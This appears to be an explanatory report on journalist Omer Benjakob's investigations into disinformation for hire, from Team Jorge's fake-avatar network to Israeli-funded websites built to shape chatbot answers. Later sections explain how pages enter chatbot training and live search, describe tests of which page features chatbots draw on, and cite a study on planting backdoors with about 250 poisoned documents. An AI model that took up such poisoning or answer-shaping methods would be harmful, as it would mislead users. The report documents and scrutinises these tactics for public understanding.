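Hanan's main product was a program called Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or AIMS, which created and ran avatars, fake online people with their own accounts and histories. AIMS gave each one a name, a nationality, an email address, a phone number to pass verification checks and photographs of a real person. It also made the avatar appear to be online from the right country. Some had Amazon accounts or Bitcoin wallets. Hanan built one for the reporters, a British woman he named "Sophia Wilde", and they later found that the photographs were of a woman who knew nothing about it.

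The program's screen showed more than 31,000 avatars in the summer and almost 40,000 by December. Hanan valued the old ones most, because a long history makes an account more believable. He was proudest of "Shannon Aiken", an avatar he said had been used to send sex toys to a politician's home to make the politician's wife suspect an affair. He told more than one version of the story, and Benjakob and Megiddo wrote that they could not know whether it was true.

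By December, AIMS could also generate posts. Hanan typed in a few keywords about Chad's ruling family and asked for ten hostile tweets, which appeared twelve seconds later. His brother Zohar said that one operator could run 300 profiles. In June 2026, Benjakob told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that this industry mainly sells the fake people and that false content matters less.

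#### What the reporters could confirm

Hanan claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful. Nobody has verified either number, but the reporters found ways to test some of his other claims.

They asked Hanan to make a hashtag trend and suggested #RIP_Emmanuel, which falsely claimed that an emu famous on the internet had died. The avatars spread it. By following the accounts that took part, the consortium found others that behaved similarly, and then the campaigns they had worked on. Benjakob and Megiddo count more than 1,800 Twitter and Facebook accounts and at least 19 campaigns in 18 countries. OCCRP counts over 1,700 accounts on Twitter alone, in 21 campaigns. Either account total is about a twentieth of the number of avatars on Hanan's screen, so the test proved that the network was real but did not confirm its full size.

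Most of the clients were private, and the consortium often could not identify them. Avatars had attacked a British health agency that was investigating a laboratory over false Covid results. They had defended Tomás Zerón, a former Mexican official wanted on charges that include torture. Others had campaigned against Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, although Zohar Hanan said the group stayed out of American party politics.

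The hacking claim had the clearest confirmation, because Hanan made a mistake. In July 2022, days before Kenya's presidential election, he opened the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, a strategist for the candidate William Ruto, and sent one of Itumbi's contacts the message "11". He meant to delete it but removed only the sender's copy, and the reporters found the recipient, who still had it. Mozambique's agriculture minister also told them that an email account Hanan had displayed appeared to be his own.

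OCCRP concluded from this that the group seemed to have meddled in the Kenyan election. Andrzejewski is more careful and says there is no definitive proof that it tried to manipulate the result. Her version is closer to the evidence. Hanan had broken into the accounts of people around Ruto, but the reporters could not establish who was paying him or what he did with the access, and Ruto won. The Guardian's *'Team Jorge' and Cambridge Analytica meddled in Nigeria election, emails reveal* has a similar gap in its evidence. In an email sent a day before the official announcement, Hanan told Cambridge Analytica that Nigeria would postpone its 2015 vote. He evidently had a good source, but the email does not show that he caused the delay.

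Hanan also claimed that he could place stories on French television, and played a genuine BFM TV clip about sanctions and the yacht trade in Monaco. When the consortium showed the clip to the channel, managers suspended the presenter, Rachid M'Barki, and opened an inquiry. M'Barki said that a lobbyist had suggested the item, that nobody had paid him and that "maybe I was tricked".

Benjakob and Megiddo judged that one tool in Hanan's sales pitch, for searching bank accounts around the world, was probably fake. Sources told them that earlier clients had doubted the financial data Hanan sold them. Hanan also presented slides from an Israeli surveillance company, TA9, with the logo removed. TA9 said that it had never dealt with him and that anyone could find the images online.

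Nir Grinberg, a disinformation researcher at Ben-Gurion University, told Benjakob and Megiddo that he doubted such campaigns were very effective. He thought their greatest effect might be to make people believe in their power and distrust everything they see online. The investigation could add to that effect, because reporting a salesman's boasts can advertise him. Benjakob and Megiddo partly avoided this by printing Grinberg's doubts and marking several claims as unproven, but they opened with the Aiken story.

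#### Replies and the ethics of the method

Tal Hanan denied "any wrongdoing" and did not answer detailed questions. Zohar Hanan said he had worked "according to the law" all his life. Lawyers for Mashi Meidan, a retired government employee who had sat in on most of the meetings, said he had never been associated with an entity called Team Jorge. Ishay Shechter, a lobbying strategist whose meeting with the reporters had led them to Hanan, denied any business relationship with him or knowledge of illegal activity. Zerón's lawyer said Zerón was not responsible for any campaign on his behalf.

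The consortium defended the deception as the only way into a closed trade. The reporters arranged for a false rumour to be spread on social media, but they told the emu's owner about it. Benjakob is impatient with colleagues who refuse to use fake accounts because a platform forbids them. He told Bettoni that technology companies exist for profit and should have no say in journalistic ethics, which reporters should settle with their editors.

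### Sock puppets at the Kohelet Policy Forum

Later in 2023 Benjakob found a much smaller case of the same trick on Wikipedia. Haaretz's *Conservative Israeli think tank uses fake accounts to skew Wikipedia*, which carries his byline in The Forward's reprint, was about the Kohelet Policy Forum, a think tank that had supplied the ideas behind the Israeli government's plan to weaken the courts. Kohelet had employed paid Wikipedia editors for years and disclosed them, as the rules require. But one of its researchers had also been running five sock puppets, extra accounts made to look like unconnected people.

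The accounts were created in May. They edited Hebrew articles on subjects in the dispute over the courts, including the legal test of "reasonableness", and supported one another in arguments with other editors. One removed criticism of Kohelet that cited TheMarker. Another described the Israel Democracy Institute, a critic of Kohelet, as a "left-wing organization" and cut a sentence about its aim of strengthening democratic institutions.

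Volunteer editors had become suspicious before the story ran, and Kohelet confirmed the breach after its own inquiry. Benjakob explained the case to outsiders and showed what the accounts had changed. Kohelet said the researcher had acted alone, in his free time and against its policy. The edit history casts doubt on the claim about free time, because one account was active nearly every day, including during working hours. Some editors wanted Wikipedia to block all of Kohelet's accounts, while others thought it had cooperated and deserved no penalty. David Shay, a veteran of Hebrew Wikipedia, called the case the most serious of its kind because of the subjects involved.

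Haaretz had an interest in the matter because the removed material included TheMarker's reporting. The article discloses this and acknowledges that nobody could measure the effect of the edits.

### The NatSec+ desk

By October 2023 Benjakob was part of what he called "de facto a 3-man investigation team", which published the newsletter NatSec+. Oded Yaron led the operation, covered arms technology and searched documents and company records. Scharf, the National Security, Cyber and OSINT editor, edited the newsletter and tracked aircraft. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is information from publicly available data.) Benjakob covered cyber and dealt with human sources, using them to check what the other two had found.

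He thought that last job set the desk apart from groups such as Bellingcat, which he said did only open-source work and "doesn't talk to people". That description of Bellingcat is too sweeping, but the Khartoum flight shows why he cared about the distinction, since flight data could show that the jet had landed but only people could say what it carried.

The desk was also meant to treat technology as politics. Benjakob complained to Bettoni that the media usually covered it as geek culture or business news, especially in Israel, which admires start-ups. He argued that people have opinions on nuclear weapons without understanding fusion, yet think they must know how digital technology works before they can have opinions on it. He tells reporters to look for the physical business behind the jargon. For example, a "cloud" is servers in a building, and a hacking company has an office with staff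 who may answer the phone.

In his experience, they often do answer, because they see themselves as ordinary technology workers doing some good. He advises giving a company a week or two's notice before publication and meeting with it off the record to correct mistakes. He said nobody had sued in two years of this reporting. Israel's military censor can also object to a story, and Benjakob treats an objection as a sign that the information is true.

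He acknowledged that his access came from belonging to a small Israeli elite, white, Jewish and from Tel Aviv, with friends and relatives throughout the industry. Many of his sources were liberals who opposed Benjamin Netanyahu and believed that selling spyware to Arab governments would help bring peace. Asked about self-censorship, he said that he faced the same pressure as any reporter who needs inside sources, though reporters don't usually have relatives in the industry they cover.

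### Should governments have spyware?

After these investigations, Benjakob opposed a ban on spyware. He told Bettoni that he had "quite a conservative position" and that governments should have spyware, under national law and international agreements, to pursue smugglers and sex traffickers. He considered it illegitimate for private companies to sell "military-level technology". He compared spyware to arms, which states have regulated for about a century.

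Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch politician and rapporteur of the European Parliament's spyware inquiry, doubted that spyware could be controlled. "This stuff is like gangrene," she said in *Flight of the Predator*. "You cannot contain it." She did not ask for a ban there, but her argument is the main reason for wanting one. If spyware spreads regardless of the rules, rules for its proper use will not protect anyone. Greece is a strong example because, although it is a democracy under EU law, members of the ruling party led the Greek parliament's inquiry, refused to call key witnesses and cleared the prime minister.

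Benjakob's examples support her case. He pointed out that Spain had lawfully used spyware against the Catalan independence movement, which he regarded as political, not armed. He called the debate over legal and illegal use "childish" because governments can justify nearly anything as national security, and he wanted public shame to help limit abuse. But if lawful surveillance can be abusive, regulating spyware doesn't settle when its use is legitimate. He would also need to say which targets the law should forbid, and he doesn't do so in the interview.

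Ending the private sales that Benjakob objects to would achieve much of what supporters of a ban want, because many governments would lose spyware altogether. Travère explains that Pegasus appealed to police forces and intelligence agencies that could not afford to develop such tools themselves. But it would not stop richer states, such as Israel, from building and using their own. Benjakob said that Israel uses surveillance technology "nonstop" on Palestinians in the West Bank, who do not have the rights of Israeli citizens.

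## Disinformation and cyber correspondent, 2024 to 2026

Benjakob's latest dated title is disinformation and cyber correspondent, which Haaretz (2026) used on 28 July to announce a podcast episode with him. Haaretz had also used it for another episode that April, and in June Indicator called him a disinformation and cyber reporter. An undated speaker biography from iMEdD also describes him as a lecturer and public speaker, and lists the podcast about the Warsaw camp as still in development. No dated source after the 2023 studies confirms his Paris research fellowship.

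### The Israeli government as client

Team Jorge had worked mostly for private clients, but in 2024 and 2025 Haaretz reported on influence campaigns that the Israeli government had paid for. In January 2024 it found that the government had bought technology to run such campaigns online, according to Michigan Public (2024). On 5 June, Haaretz and The New York Times both reported that the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had hired Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Stoic used fake news and social media accounts to spread pro-Israel and anti-Muslim messages, mainly to Black Democratic lawmakers and young progressives, according to The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign*.

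The Times, relying on documents and four Israeli officials, reported that the ministry budgeted about $2 million for the operation, which used hundreds of fake accounts posing as Americans. Outside researchers had noticed similar activity months earlier. In February the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab identified a network of fake accounts that attacked staff of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks online disinformation, found that the network's messages targeted Black Democrats in Congress. The case is fairly strong because the evidence for the accounts and the evidence for the money came from different sources. Amichai Chikli, the diaspora affairs minister, denied the allegation, and Stoic did not comment. The Times judged the campaign "sloppy" and without widespread impact.

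In October 2025 Haaretz and TheMarker reported on a Persian-language campaign. According to Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran*, its avatars posed as Iranians and promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, and its operators used deepfake videos and invented news reports. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded an influence campaign* reports that the campaign had Israeli funding and had recruited native Persian speakers.

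Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats, published a parallel study. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 fake profiles on X that urged Iranians to revolt. The network was created in 2023 but was almost inactive until January 2025. Citizen Lab found that its activity was at least partly synchronised with Israel's military campaign, which included air strikes on Tehran's Evin Prison (Dawn). The researchers concluded that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. They inferred this from outside the network, and timing alone can't rule out sympathisers who reacted quickly to the news. The newspapers' reporting adds evidence about recruitment and funding, which the researchers couldn't get from the accounts' behaviour.

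These stories fall within Benjakob's beat, but the outlets that retold them credit the newspapers rather than individual reporters, so his share in them is uncertain. His role is clearer in an investigation with the newspaper Libération into a smear operation that an Israeli firm calling itself BlackCore ran against French mayoral candidates. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, mentioned the operation in a June 2026 report, which gives the investigation some outside support.

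### How a web page reaches a chatbot

Benjakob came to the subject of artificial intelligence through Wikipedia. In October 2023 he told Bettoni that he still covered its editors and the people trying to influence them because "Wikipedia feeds Google, feeds ChatGPT," so manipulating it would have "massive effects". This is a fair description of how these products work, but he gave no measurement to support his prediction about the effects.

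A web page can affect a chatbot's answers through training or live search. In training, developers adjust a language model's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous collection of text well. They take much of this text from Common Crawl, a public repository of billions of web pages, and usually filter it before training. A claim that recurs often in the collection becomes more likely to appear in the model's answers. In live search, the chatbot searches the web for the user's question and writes an answer from a few of the results, usually with links.

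A chatbot's live search can pick up a new page within days, and the link lets the reader check it. Training is slower, because a crawler must copy the page before a developer trains a new model. But Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, finds training more worrying, because a chatbot cites no source for what it learned that way. "You won't be able to fact-check it," he said in The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026).

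Manipulators on Wikipedia have to get past its volunteers, who grew suspicious of Kohelet's sock puppets before Haaretz reported on them. Someone who builds a new website doesn't face those volunteers, but the site starts without Wikipedia's reputation.

### Brad Parscale's websites

Israel paid for websites of this kind. Haaretz's *AI hasbara* (6 November 2025) reported that the government was spending millions of dollars to recover support in the United States, partly by influencing search results and chatbots. (Hasbara is the Hebrew term for Israel's public diplomacy.) One four-month, $6 million contract went to Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The contract included a "Search and Language Operation" to affect how systems such as ChatGPT and Claude framed issues.

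Haaretz described this as the first known attempt by a state to manipulate chatbots' answers, according to The New Arab's *Israel funds AI, church and VR propaganda campaigns to rebuild US support*. The contract is public because the Foreign Agents Registration Act, an American law, requires people who work for foreign governments to disclose it. A state that hired nobody in the United States would have left no such record, so there may have been earlier attempts.

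Clock Tower X had set up at least 11 websites by March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Paxpoint is about Israel's commitment to peace, Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Each looks independent but carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it for Israel. Most draw only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which concluded that chatbots were the main audience.

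Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped design the sites. Its staff and Parscale's built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it drew on. They found that such a system is more likely to draw on pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026).

The cost of the chatbot work alone is unclear because Clock Tower X also ran digital advertising and a text-message campaign. Drop Site News puts the contract at $46.5 million, and The Guardian found $15 million in payments between October 2025 and March 2026. The contract required at least 50 million advertising impressions a month.

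Benjakob argued on Haaretz's podcast in April 2026 that the campaign had strayed from its supposed focus of fighting antisemitism online. Other reporting supports him. Ynet reported that an Israeli Foreign Ministry official told Time that another aim was to stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel. The Washington Examiner found that many articles on the sites defended the war with Iran.

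Parscale confirmed to the Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search engines and chatbots. He denied running a "foreign influence campaign", said he was correcting false Iranian claims and pointed out that his filings disclosed the work. Israel's foreign ministry has likewise denied running "influence operations" aimed at Americans. People who read only a chatbot's answer may never see that the filings disclosed the work. Drop Site News asked chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. The answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini included the Israeli connection, while those from Perplexity and Copilot did not.

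In August 2026 another American contractor, Piro, registered a website that was harder to recognise as advocacy. In nine days the site published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, under the name of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which does not seem to exist as a legal entity. Nearly every headline opens with a question that someone might type into a chatbot. The Guardian found that the reports cite reputable sources, but 88 of them also cite the same study of antisemitic Facebook comments, even when the subject is land registration. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, said the firm was hired to counter misinformation with verifiable facts.

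### Has anyone measured an effect?

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material, but the team would not release any data. Several news organisations, including Politico, ran their own tests. Politico's results appear in Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*.

| Who tested, in 2026 | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, March | Parscale's | Could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them |
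| Axios, April | Parscale's | ChatGPT cited none in a search that used wording from one of them |
| Drop Site News, July | Parscale's | Perplexity gave Allyvia as its top source; Copilot also cited the sites |
| Politico, August | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited it in answers to neutral questions |
| The Guardian, August | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT linked to four reports, with a warning about the institute's funding |

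These tests show that live search can bring the sites into an answer, but not that the sites changed what the answer said. When Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes", but it might have done so without Allyvia. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions many times, with the sites available to the chatbot and with them blocked. The Guardian's result suggests that critical reporting can reach chatbots the same way the propaganda does, since ChatGPT drew its warning partly from the Quincy Institute's work.

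The evidence about training is weaker. Pages from seven of Parscale's sites appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's July index, a tiny share, and nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether a developer kept them. Drop Site News cited an October 2025 Anthropic study which found that about 250 malicious documents can plant a "backdoor", a hidden fault set off by a particular trigger, in a model of any size. That number can't be applied to political persuasion, because no other pages compete with an invented trigger, while the web is full of writing about Gaza.

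Drop Site News nevertheless said in its headline that the campaign was working, and cited disinformation experts who had reviewed its analysis. A few citations and an entry in Common Crawl are not enough to show that the campaign was working.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most careful test of chatbots and state propaganda, though it did not cover Israeli sites. Reporters and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July they asked six chatbots a neutral question and a leading one about each story. On average the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The summaries that search engines place above their results did worse.

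This is only partly reassuring about Parscale's sites, because NPR tested specific false claims, which a chatbot can check against other reports. A site that selects true facts to favour Israel may contain no false claims to debunk.

Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, found in a working paper that chatbots make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This suggests that new websites would be more likely to influence answers to obscure questions than to much-covered ones about Gaza. NPR also described a study in Nature in which models spoke more favourably of China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control of the media. Propaganda can apparently affect what models say when a state dominates the writing in a language, but a dozen English-language websites come nowhere near that dominance.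 Benjakob's "massive effects" remain possible but unproven.

### Fake people and the Israeli election

Benjakob thinks disinformation for hire mainly sells fake people, such as Jorge's avatars, which he told Indicator are "realer than my mom." The campaigns in the United States and Iran fit this view, since both relied on invented citizens. Parscale's work fits it less well, because his firm put its name on the sites, and a chatbot that uses them can pass on the message without a fake person.

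Benjakob once dismissed AI as a "hype cycle that is mostly compensating for the enshittification of Google", meaning the decline in the quality of Google's search. But by 2026 he had built AI tools for his own reporting. One transcribes Hebrew and English without sending his conversations with sources to the cloud. He told Bettoni that he writes his notes in code and had once worked on an entire project on paper. The other tools search his screenshots and organize company registry documents.

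The July podcast was about the coming Israeli election, which *Israel's Most Consequential Election* (Byman, Sachs and Patja, 2026) placed on 27 October. The hosts asked whether Israel should update its election laws for the digital age, and Benjakob discussed how hard it is to tell pro-Iranian campaigns from pro-Netanyahu ones.

A fake supporter of Netanyahu could be the work of Iran, an Israeli activist or a hired firm, and the posts might look the same. Iran's campaigns aim to cause political instability and weaken social cohesion, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026). An operator can pursue those aims by inflaming either side. Israel Hayom (2026) reported that Iranian operators also keep their accounts and websites separate so that investigators cannot connect them.

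If Benjakob is right about fake people, a law against false statements would miss much of the problem, because avatars can be used to spread opinions and true stories. Rules on who runs and pays for a campaign would cover more of it, but they have gaps too. Covert Iranian operators would not register at all. The Guardian also found that the advertising group Havas ended its American subsidiary's registration as an agent of Israel in October 2025, a week after its German company began paying American contractors directly. Havas no longer had to file, though the contractors still did.
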